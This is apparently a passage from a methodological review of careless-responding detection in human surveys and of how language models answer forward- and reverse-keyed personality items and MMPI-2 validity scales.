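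Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021) got much worse results in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*. They tested six indices on simulated answers and then on answers from 605 people, 244 of whom they had told to finish quickly without reading carefully. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of careless people flagged and the share of careful people not flagged. Chance is 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scored 1.00 on simulated random answers and 0.53 on people. Response variability fell from 0.89 to 0.52, and none of the six indices scored above 0.55 on people. The questionnaire may partly explain the poor results, because its items correlated so weakly that the researchers had to accept antonym pairs with a correlation of only −0.20.

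A machine-learning classifier that used both answers and response times reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66. In a test sample of 180 people, 18 of them careless, it flagged about 11 of the careless people and about 47 of the 162 careful ones, so about four out of five flags were wrong. Even a moderately accurate index can be wrong about most of the people it flags when few people in the sample are careless.

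### Different kinds of carelessness

Denison and Wiernik argue that an experiment can only test an index on the kind of carelessness that the experiment produces. They were criticising a 2020 experiment in which Goldammer and others had one group alternate between pages of careful answers and pages where they could choose any option. This makes answers inconsistent but produces few long runs of the same answer, which are what the long-string index detects. Such runs do occur in real surveys, and Denison and Wiernik cite a large online sample in which 3.5% of people chose the same option again and again. They suggest giving participants a realistic goal instead, such as finishing quickly.

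Participants in the 2024 experiments were told to look careless, but the conscripts also had to avoid getting caught, which discourages long runs of identical answers. The online participants had no reason to hide, and the long-string index still reached only about 0.70. This partly answers the objection, though people following instructions to look careless are still making an effort, unlike people who are really bored.

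Unreadable items avoid this problem because nobody has to pretend. *Identifying Careless Survey Respondents Through Machine Learning* (2025) had 625 people answer 16 meaningful items mixed with 16 gibberish ones made of invented words and stray symbols. Participants knew that some items would be meaningless and that they could choose any answer to those. The researchers then tested whether each index could distinguish a person's answers to the gibberish items from their answers to the meaningful ones.

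The ranking was almost the reverse of the one in Goldammer and colleagues' experiments. With cut-offs that balanced the two kinds of error, response variability misclassified about 14% of the answer sets, and the long-string index misclassified between 14% and 25%. Even-odd consistency and two person-fit statistics misclassified between 67% and 80%, and Mahalanobis distance misclassified 83%. Error rates this far above 50% mean that these indices systematically scored the gibberish answers as more normal than the meaningful ones. Most people had given the same answer to a whole block of gibberish items, which looks very consistent, and the meaningful items included no reverse-keyed ones that could have exposed this pattern.

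The researchers also trained a classifier on the two kinds of answers. It was wrong 6% to 7% of the time on people it had not seen. When they applied it to the meaningful items, it flagged about 5% of people as careless. Their longest run of identical answers averaged 12.7 out of 16 items, compared with 4.7 for everyone else. The classifier seems to have learned mainly to recognise straight-lining, so it might do less well with conscripts who are trying not to get caught.

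### How carelessness can raise internal consistency

Internal consistency can be high even when a scale's items are meaningless. Researchers often think of careless answers as noise, which should lower consistency, and in Goldammer and colleagues' second online experiment, Cronbach's alpha for extraversion did fall from 0.90 to 0.08 when people became careless throughout. But the gibberish scales had alphas of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 to 0.94 for the meaningful scales in the same survey.

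Keying explains much of this difference. Suppose some careless people tick 2 all the way down a 5-point scale and others tick 4. Among these people, two items keyed the same way have a correlation of +1. If one of the items is reverse-keyed, reverse-scoring it changes the first group's scores to 2 and 4 and the second group's to 4 and 2, so the correlation is −1. The same habit therefore makes a scale look reliable when all its items are keyed the same way, but unreliable when half of them are reverse-keyed.

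When Ertuna and colleagues removed the 126 students who had failed the attention check in their survey, alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.77 and from 0.78 to 0.84 in the two subscales with reverse-keyed items. In the subscale without any, it fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.838. Nearly all of the 126 (97%) had failed the check by choosing "Agree" or "Strongly Agree", so their carelessness was closer to acquiescence than to random answering.

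Random answers can raise internal consistency. Suppose 90 out of 100 people attentively answer 1 to two statements about rare symptoms, and the other ten answer at random. The items are unrelated within each group, but random answers average 3, so the careless people tend to score higher on both items. Across all 100 people, the expected correlation is about 0.64, which gives an alpha of 0.78. *Careless Responding* (2024) argues that carelessness frequently produces false or inflated findings, and that most psychologists underestimate this.

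### Attentive people who contradict themselves

Careful people can also give contradictory answers to reverse-keyed items. *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008) counts a misresponse when someone answers on the same side of the neutral point to both a reversed and a non-reversed item. Across four experiments and a set of published data, this happened about 20% of the time, which is probably more than carelessness alone can explain, given the usual estimates of how common carelessness is.

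Researchers suspected early on that careless responding could make negatively keyed items form a factor of their own, as if they measured a separate trait. Denison and Wiernik trace research on carelessness back to work such as Schmitt and Stults's 1985 study of these factors. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters distinguish three features of an item that can cause misresponse: it can be reversed relative to the other items, contain a negation, or be about the opposite concept. On an anxiety scale, "I am not anxious" is reversed and negated, while "I am calm" is reversed and about the opposite concept. "I am not calm" is not reversed, but the "not" can still confuse a reader. The paper attributes some misresponse to a lack of motivation to process items in detail, but a motivated reader can make these mistakes too. Someone with an ordinary income can also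 disagree with both "I am rich" and "I am poor" without making a mistake.

If everyone had a 20% chance of misresponding on each of ten independent pairs, a researcher who flagged people with four or more contradictions would flag about 12% of them, even though everyone was equally careless. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, still cautiously recommend reversed items. These items help control acquiescence and interrupt mindless answering, but they can lower reliability and complicate the factor structure.

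### Finding where carelessness begins

Most indices give one score for the whole questionnaire, although many people start carefully and then lose interest. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, developed a method called CODERS that looks for the item at which a person's behaviour changes. It first trains a small neural network, an autoencoder, on everyone's answers. For a 300-item personality inventory with 30 subscales, the network compresses each person's answers into 30 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original 300. It can rebuild answers that follow the usual relationships between items, but it does badly with random ones. The error for each item is:

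error = [(x − x̂) / (L − 1)]²

Here x is the actual answer, x̂ is the rebuilt answer and L is the number of response options. On a five-point scale, the error is 0.02 if the network rebuilds a 5 as 4.5, and 0.56 if it rebuilds a 5 as 2.

The method also records the length of the run or repeating pattern that each answer belongs to, so both 3-3-3-3 and 1-3-1-3 count. A statistical test then compares the averages of both measures before and after each item. If the largest difference is big enough, the method marks the item where it occurs as the change point.

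In simulations with 500 respondents and 300 items, CODERS missed 18% to 26% of the people who became careless somewhere between the 30th and 270th item. When it found a change, its estimate of where the change happened was off by two or three items on average. It found nearly all straight-lining and repeating patterns. But when random answering started in the first half, it missed about three quarters of cases even at its most lenient setting. It caught very few people who chose randomly among the three middle options, and it missed people who were careless for a while and then recovered.

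Welz and Alfons then applied CODERS to 20,993 people who had completed a 300-item inventory online. Depending on how strict the test was, it flagged between 181 and 856 of them and placed the change in their answering at around item 145 on average. Even-odd consistency flagged 140 people and psychometric antonyms flagged 284, but only 11 people were on both lists. At its most lenient setting, CODERS flagged 10 of the people on the even-odd list and 24 of those on the antonym list. Welz and Alfons attribute the small overlap to purpose, since CODERS is meant to detect a change and the older indices are meant to detect carelessness overall. Some flags must also be false, because at the most lenient setting a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 200 flags in a sample of this size even if everyone were attentive.

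A change point doesn't always mark the start of carelessness. One participant repeated the pattern 5-5-3-3-3 for almost half of the questionnaire and then switched to similar patterns. Another seems to have been careless at first and attentive from item 63. The method misses people who keep the same habit from the first item to the last, such as always agreeing, because their way of answering never changes.

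### Carelessness and missing opinions

The careless participants in these experiments usually had opinions. In Goldammer and colleagues' online experiments, they carefully described their own personality only minutes before answering carelessly. In the second experiment, the group that later answered carelessly throughout had alphas between 0.85 and 0.94 in the careful round. When the indices flagged these people's second set of answers, they correctly detected that the answers no longer reflected the people's view of themselves, not that the people lacked one.

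None of the experiments tested the opposite case, attentive people who have no opinion on what a readable item asks. Such people could get almost any score. They will look inconsistent if they guess or agree with everything, but they will pass every check if they invent a position and stick to it throughout, as respondent D did on each form. The gibberish items come closest to testing this, since nobody has an opinion about an unreadable sentence. But they give people nothing to respond to, while a real statement about electricity supply can prompt a reaction even in someone who has never thought about it.

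The most direct test would be to ask people the same questions again and check whether those with suspicious scores give less stable answers. None of these studies reports this. In each of Goldammer and colleagues' online experiments, about 240 people answered carefully both times, but the second round followed immediately, so they could still remember their first answers. A better test would ask the same people unfamiliar policy questions two years apart, as in Converse's panel, and check whether the indices from the first interview predict who changes sides in the second.

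## Models answering as themselves: forward-keyed against reverse-keyed items

Most studies of language models' "personality" give a human questionnaire to a model in its default character and report the scores. Comparing the model's answers to items that point in opposite directions is a quick way to check these scores. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as being introverted and being extraverted.

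The questionnaire had 50 items on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sühr and colleagues flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average for the forward-keyed items. They call the difference agree bias. Someone whose answers follow the content should get roughly the same average from both kinds of item, so their agree bias should be near 0. A program that always answers 5 gets 5 − 1 = 4, because flipping turns its reverse-keyed answers into 1s.

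Among about a million people who answered the same items online, the average agree bias was close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored up to 1.5, which is very rare in people. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is weaker evidence, since about one person in nine scores at least that high. The measure also pools all five traits. If some traits have more forward-keyed items than others, a model with an uneven profile could show a little agree bias without contradicting itself.

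### Separating trait from bias

Three models are too few to study how models differ from each other. Meyer and colleagues tested 56, and they analysed each trait separately with a simple model of how an answer comes about:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait level is θ, their response bias is b, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer to that item. For a forward-keyed item, the two midpoints cancel and leave θ + b + ε. For a reverse-keyed item, the result is 2m − θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items makes ε mostly cancel out, so the average forward answer F and the average reverse answer R are:

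F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Respondent C, who agreed with almost everything on the earlier answer sheets, averages 4.25 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. That gives a trait of 3, the midpoint, and a bias b of +1.25. Agree bias equals F + R − 6, which is twice b, so Sühr and colleagues' results correspond to a b of 0.3 for GPT-4 and up to 0.75 for the other two models.

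The two formulas differ mainly in one sign, and researchers have confused them. An audit of synthetic respondents used F − R to measure acquiescence, even though this difference grows when answers follow the items' content. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) later corrected the audit's error.

The formula also doesn't account for the ends of the scale. A model with a trait of 4 and a bias of +1.5 should average 5.5 on forward-keyed items and 3.5 on reverse-keyed ones. It can't answer above 5, so its estimated trait is 3.75 instead of 4, and its estimated bias is 1.25 instead of 1.5. A strong bias therefore pulls the estimated trait towards the midpoint. If a model answers 5 to everything, its estimated trait is 3, whatever its answers would have been without the bias.

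### What 56 models answered

With many respondents, the correlation between F and R shows what they mainly differ in. If people differ only in how anxious they are, those with a higher F have a lower R, and the correlation is −1. If they differ only in how readily they agree, those with a higher F also have a higher R, and the correlation is +1. For mixtures, assuming that trait and bias are independent, the covariance is:

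Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

Here σ_b² is the variance of the bias between respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. The trait variance has a minus sign because the trait raises F and lowers R. F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², if there are enough items to ignore the noise. Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

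bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of +0.6 means bias accounts for 80% of the differences between respondents, and a correlation of −0.8 means it accounts for 10%.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the 300-item inventory, which has 60 items per trait, between 40% and 60% of them reverse-keyed. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ten were proprietary. All 56 had gone through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers told each model to act as a respondent and reply with only one of the permitted answers, without assigning it a persona. The table compares the models' correlations with those of 20,993 people.

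| Trait | All 56 models | Without the five that gave one answer throughout | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The five models that gave the same answer to every item had between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Removing them weakens the correlations but does not change their signs.

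Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, so the contradictions might have come from misreading. Meyer and colleagues checked this by recalculating the correlations without the negated reverse-keyed items. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so negation explains little of the result.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation between proprietary models' forward and reverse averages was weaker but still positive, though ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

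How the proprietary models compare with people depends on the benchmark. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. But a person's estimated bias includes noise. If random influences move each answer by about one point, an unbiased person who answers 60 items will often seem to have a bias of about 0.1 in either direction. Meyer and colleagues therefore also compared the models with the average of all the people, and by this measure the proprietary models were more biased on every trait. This comparison understates people's bias, because averaging cancels real biases in opposite directions as well as noise.

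### How keying affects internal consistency

Response bias affects internal consistency in the same way as ticking one box all the way down: it raises the correlation between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying. The formula for an answer also predicts how large the effect should be. With many items, a share p of them reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items is roughly:

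average correlation = [σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²] / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_ε²)

Here σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. Suppose models don't differ in the trait and bias makes up 61% of the total variance. The average correlation is then 0.61 if every item is forward-keyed, 0.22 if a fifth are reverse-keyed, and about 0 if half are. With a limited number of items, the average correlation falls slightly below zero when exactly half are reverse-keyed, and Cronbach's alpha becomes negative. If respondents differ only in the trait, keying makes no difference.

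Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one thing. Five measured the Big Five traits, and 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can be keyed too. If the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, someone who likes risk will switch letters to follow it, while a respondent who simply favours B will keep choosing B.

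Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' internal consistency. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, normally considered very good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. For people, the same correlation between keying and consistency was only −0.41. People were less consistent than models on the mostly forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones.

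The researchers repeated the test under ten conditions. They varied whether models could see earlier items, whether answers were generated or read from the models' probabilities, and the order of the options. In two further conditions, models answered after seeing real people's recorded answers. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and was about the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran these extra conditions only on the open models.

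Scores can depend on which items a researcher chooses. If a model has a trait of 3 and a bias of +1, it will average 4 on both forward- and reverse-keyed neuroticism items. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would score it 4 and make it look anxious, while one with only reverse-keyed items would score it 2 after reversal and make it look calm. Meyer and colleagues calculated both profiles for every model, and the two differed noticeably even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

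Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, got much more consistent answers from a questionnaire with mixed keying. Contreras wrote 240 rating-scale items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and reverse-keyed about half of them. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, in a fresh context each time. Contreras then kept 100 items, in five groups whose items varied together across models. Alpha was at least 0.93 in every group, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same group differed by at most 0.22 points.

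The boldness and verbosity groups had hardly any reverse-keyed items left, so their high alphas may partly reflect bias. The other three groups are better evidence that models can differ consistently in how they describe themselves. But Contreras kept items because they varied together, which tends to remove items on which models contradicted themselves. Averaging 30 answers also removes noise that remains in a single answer. The results therefore don't show whether the consistency came from more suitable items or from how Contreras selected them.

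The consistent answers were also only weakly related to behaviour. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' own descriptions was 0.09. Verbosity was the only partial exception, at 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it much more guarded.

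Sühr and colleagues had already warned against relying on alpha. When the language models answered as 100 briefly described people and could see their earlier answers, alpha averaged 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, but a statistical model with five separate traits fitted these answers poorly.

### No position, or the same position?

A bias share of 81% to 90% describes the differences between models, not the proportion of a model's answers that bias determines. The share can be high because the models' biases vary a lot or because their traits hardly vary.

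For example, if people's traits have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.17, bias accounts for about 10% of the differences between them. If models have the same spread of biases but their traits have a standard deviation of only 0.07, the bias share is about 86%. In the extreme case where every model had been trained into the same character, kind and diligent, with an agreeableness of 4, the bias share would be 100%. Alpha would then be zero or negative on a balanced scale, even though every model clearly agreed with kind statements and rejected unkind ones.

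There is good evidence that training gives models a similar character. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models before and after assistant training. After training, the models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one standard deviation lower in neuroticism. Their scores on most traits also varied less when the researchers repeated the questions with different prompts and temperatures. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models and found that differences between them accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If models differ this little, it matters less that most of the difference is bias.

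Meyer and colleagues' trait estimates partly answer this objection. The estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, whereas a shared kind and calm character should have put them well above it for agreeableness and well below it for neuroticism. The open models' biases were also large in absolute terms. Averaged over all the instruments with both kinds of keying, the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. So the high bias share does not come only from a lack of trait differences.

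Other researchers have found models scoring far from the midpoint, though. The nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly scored high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness. They scored low on dominance and on sadistic impulses. A general tendency to agree or disagree would not easily produce this whole pattern.

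How researchers asked the questions may explain some of the disagreement. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. With one question per prompt, its scores were close to the midpoint, at 3.25 for conscientiousness, 3.64 for agreeableness and 2.87 for neuroticism. With 20 questions per prompt, they moved to 4.20, 4.41 and 2.02. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

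Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a fresh context, which may have kept some models near the midpoint because a single item looks less like a personality test. The nine models that scored far from the midpoint also received one item at a time, but their prompt included information about the questionnaire. This could explain why they gave more desirable answers, although the two groups of models were also very different.

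Some of the clustering is also built into the calculation. The five models that always gave the same answer have a trait score of exactly 3, and the limits of the scale pull the scores of other strongly biased models towards 3. Definite answers can also cancel out. A model might consistently agree that it worries about making mistakes and deny that it loses its temper. Both statements count towards neuroticism, so its average could be 3.

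The evidence suggests different explanations for different models. Many of the open models seem to follow an item's content only weakly and to strongly prefer one part of the scale. The large proprietary models follow the content more closely, and their lack of trait differences probably owes more to similar training. The bias share does not show in either case that an individual model has no stable position. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether its answers to each pair of opposite items reverse as they should.

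Models do differ consistently in other ways. Kriegmair and Wulff separated each model's general preference for high or low ratings from its ratings of particular words. On average, 16.9% of the variance came from particular models rating particular words in their own way. This share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of pleasantness to 34.0% for ratings of gender association. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on other scales than from other models' deviations. These results show that bias and noise don't account for every difference between models, although the models were rating words rather than themselves.

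### Items that assume a human life

The formula for bias can also count sincere answers as bias. A model might answer 1 to "I like to go to parties" because it can't go to any, and 1 to "I prefer to spend the evening at home" because it has no home. The formula gives it a trait score of 3 and a bias of −2, the most extreme possible, even though both answers depend on what the statements say. If some models deny all such statements and others answer as a person would, this difference will look like a difference in bias.

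*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) likens using human tests on AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Zierahn and colleagues found that personality items written for people did not adequately describe models, while some adapted items did. Even on the inventory that did best in this assessment, models hardly differed, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92.

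Models often decline to answer such items when they can. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, the nine models gave no usable rating for about 27% of the items on emotional stability and 25% of those on extraversion, even after five attempts. For dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses, the figure was below 3.4%. Meyer and colleagues restricted the open models to the permitted ratings, so these models could not decline. A model that would otherwise have declined may have given whatever rating it tends to favour. If so, its bias should be strongest on the items that models decline most often. Researchers could check this by comparing the bias on each type of item with how often models decline it.

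Unsuitable items can't explain all of the bias, however. Models that gave the same rating to all 300 items did not treat items about parties differently from the rest. Bias also averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments, compared with 0.30 on personality, even though the risk instruments include choices between lotteries, which don't assume a body. In one of these lottery tasks, keying coincides with whether the lotteries involve gains or losses, so a model that treats losses differently could seem to prefer an option label.

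### Where the bias might come from

Sühr and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback might cause the bias towards agreement. If the people who rate a model's replies prefer those that agree with them, the model may learn to agree in general. This explanation fits their three models, which all leaned towards agreement. It fits Meyer and colleagues' 56 models less well, because some leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. All 56 had been through assistant training, so the study can't show whether the bias existed before that training.

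A wish to look good would instead move the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, because the model would agree that it is kind and deny that it is cruel. The formula would count this as part of the trait. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) shows this effect in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored as more agreeable and less neurotic when instructed to make a good impression. But when Salecha and colleagues reworded every item as its negation, the shift in GPT-4's scores between small and large batches fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points, so desirability was not the only influence. Agreement could not explain the shift either, since it stayed almost the same when they worded every item positively.

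Another possibility is that models favour particular words or numbers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify mostly legal texts, first by choosing between two named options and then by answering yes or no. In English, all five gave a larger share of answers equivalent to "no" in the yes-or-no format. When the models were asked whether they disagreed with a classification, so that "no" meant accepting it, Braun again reported a bias towards "no" in four of the five. But Braun measured this against how often the models had earlier chosen the option that "yes" now stood for. All five said "no" less often than they had chosen the option that "no" now stood for. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen that option 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times. The results don't establish a preference for the word "no", because the models may instead have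 tended to reject whatever classification the question proposed, or misread the double negative. The English pattern also may not carry over to how models rate their own personality, since the questions had correct answers and there was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Meyer and colleagues do not establish the cause of the bias. They suggest that it may be smaller on personality items because the training data contain more text about personality tests than about risk instruments. They also propose reversing the response scale for half of an instrument's items, which nobody had tried at the time. A model that favours high numbers would then express agreement on some items and disagreement on others, without any change to the statements.

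Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of the bias were fairly stable within each model, especially across scales from the same questionnaire, and less so between questionnaires and tasks. This is unlike a bored person's random answers, which change when the person fills in the form again. A biased model may repeat its answers almost perfectly, so repeatability does not rule out bias. The nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* answered so consistently across five runs at their default temperatures that a classifier could identify the model from its answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

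### One respondent per model, at temperature zero

Meyer and colleagues count each model as one respondent, so their sample of 56 is small, and the models are less independent than 56 people would be. For example, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 count as two respondents, although the same company trained them in similar ways. The correlations are therefore probably less certain than the published intervals suggest. For extraversion, the interval runs from +0.69 to +0.88, so even a much wider one would probably still exclude the negative correlations found in people.

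Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model is an individual or a population from which each prompt draws a different respondent. If it is a population, Meyer and colleagues tested only one member of each model's population, the default assistant. They defend this choice on the grounds that most users encounter the default assistant.

They also used temperature 0, which affects both estimates by exaggerating slight preferences. If a model gives "4" a probability of 51% and "2" a probability of 49% on forward-keyed items, and the reverse on reverse-keyed items, its trait score is 4 at temperature 0 but only 3.02 if the researcher averages its possible answers, weighted by probability. If it prefers "4" by the same margin on every item, its bias is +1 instead of +0.02.

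Meyer and colleagues think sampling would be unlikely to change their results much because the effects are so large. The relationship between keying and consistency also held when the probabilities were read directly. Salecha and colleagues found similar shifts towards desirable answers at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. But none of these checks shows how large each model's bias would be at its normal temperature.

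The results are also from models that companies have since replaced. The proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested in April and May 2026 were three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, one Gemini, two Qwen models and Grok 4.2. Their study does not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may be even less biased, since the proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but size had only a weak effect among the open models, which is a reason not to assume so.

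## A clinical inventory's consistency scales applied to models

Meyer and colleagues had to calculate their own measure of bias, because most personality questionnaires have no official check for contradictory answers. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2 (MMPI-2), which clinicians use to assess mental disorders, has two such checks, each with a fixed list of item pairs and a standard cut-off. Its 567 items allow only "true" or "false" as answers, so they are not Likert items.

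### How VRIN and TRIN work

The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) is designed to detect random answering by counting contradictions within pairs of items with similar or opposite content. In an invented example, someone who answers "true" to "I sleep well most nights" and "false" to "I usually get a good night's sleep" gets a point. The University of Minnesota Press's training slides, *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), list 47 pairs, 12 of which can count in two ways.

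The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) is meant to detect people who give the same answer whatever the item says. It uses only pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as the invented pair "I am usually cheerful" and "I am gloomy most of the time". Answering "true" to both items can raise the score, and answering "false" to both can lower it, but most pairs count in only one direction. The scale scores 14 pairs for two "true" answers and nine for two "false" answers. One-way scoring makes sense for the cheerful and gloomy items, because someone with an even temper could honestly answer "false" to both.

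Clinicians convert the raw count x into a T-score, using the average μ and standard deviation σ of a norm group:

T = 50 + 10(x − μ) / σ

A T-score of 80 is three standard deviations above the norm group's average. If VRIN is above 80, the publisher considers the whole profile uninterpretable. TRIN's T-score never goes below 50, and a letter shows the direction. A score above 80T indicates too many "true" answers, and one above 80F indicates too many "false" answers. Researchers use these cut-offs to exclude people from studies. For example, *Pain management program outcomes in veterans with chronic pain* excluded 16 patients who scored at least 80 on VRIN or at least 100 on a scale of rarely endorsed items.

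Suppose a respondent ignores the statements and answers "true" with the same probability every time. The table shows how often this respondent would contradict themselves, and by how much their "true" pairs would outnumber their "false" pairs on TRIN.

| Probability of "true" | Different answers to similar items | "True" to both opposites | "False" to both opposites | Expected TRIN balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
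| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 77% | 35% | 59% | 5% | 7.8 |
| 96% | 8% | 92% | 0.2% | 12.9 |

A respondent who answers by coin toss contradicts themselves on half of the similar pairs but has a TRIN balance near zero. One who nearly always answers "true" rarely contradicts themselves on similar pairs but has a TRIN balance close to the maximum of 14. A normal score on one scale therefore does not offset an extreme score on the other.

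### GPT-3.5 at the top of the scale

In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave the MMPI-2 to GPT-3.5, typing in the statements by hand, which took more than three and a half hours. Speed asked the model to pretend not to be an AI, because OpenAI's models otherwise kept saying that they were. At item 489, on alcohol and drugs, GPT-3.5 refused to continue, so Speed skipped the item and finished in a new chat.

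GPT-3.5 answered "true" 77% of the time. Its VRIN score of 61 was within the normal range, but its TRIN score was 120, the highest possible. Speed acknowledged that this made the results questionable but interpreted them anyway, because other scales suggested that the answers were not random. The model scored 96 on the schizophrenia scale and 83 on the paranoia scale, which Speed said would indicate significant psychopathology if the profile was valid.

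But TRIN does not measure randomness, and a normal VRIN score can't rule out a habit of answering "true". As the table shows, a respondent who ignored every statement and answered "true" 77% of the time would contradict themselves on only 35% of similar pairs. GPT-3.5 also had the lowest possible scores on the L and K scales, which fits a habit of answering "true". The L scale detects people who claim unusual virtues, and all 15 of its items count when answered "false". The K scale measures defensiveness, and 29 of its 30 items count when answered "false". Speed noted that many "true" answers can lower K, but interpreted the low L score as a sign of education and a relaxed mind.

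Speed tried to repeat the test six weeks later, but by then GPT-3.5 would no longer reliably pretend, and Speed stopped at item 190. The profile therefore comes from a single session.

### Personas in MindShift

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used the inventory on a much larger scale, with 41 models. Each prompt began with one of 100 short self-descriptions, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. It then quoted one statement from the MMPI-2 and ended just before the answer, leaving the model to complete the text with "true" or "false". This format also works for base models, which have not had assistant training. The models answered each statement in a fresh context, at temperature 0.

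The researchers then added a psychological description to each persona. They wrote three for each of the inventory's 15 content scales, which cover problems such as anxiety, anger and low self-esteem. The three for depression describe someone who is always in a good mood, someone who is sometimes pessimistic, and someone who is always brooding and has suicidal thoughts. Combining the 45 descriptions with 100 personas gives 4,500 answer sheets per model, in addition to the 100 without a psychological description.

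Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time, because of its TRIN score. For the other models, they compared VRIN with Cronbach's alpha. Most models had alphas around 0.8, similar to people's. Alpha tended to decline from a VRIN of about 60 and was untrustworthy above 80. The researchers concluded that the validity scales identify compromised model profiles.

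The case for TRIN is fairly strong because another result in the same study supports it. The researchers checked whether each model's scores changed in the right direction when they changed the persona's psychological description. For example, a persona with a strong description of depression should score higher on depression than the same persona without it. Falcon-7B Instruct got 55% of these comparisons right, the lowest figure among the 29 models listed and close to the 50% expected by chance, while the best model got 91%. Falcon's answers therefore depended very little on the persona, as its TRIN score suggested.

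Despite the exclusion, Falcon-7B Instruct appears in the study's main results. The researchers suggest that assistant training may have amplified its fears, obsessiveness and social discomfort, because it scored higher on these scales than the base Falcon model. A stronger tendency to answer "true" would be a simpler explanation for the higher scores.

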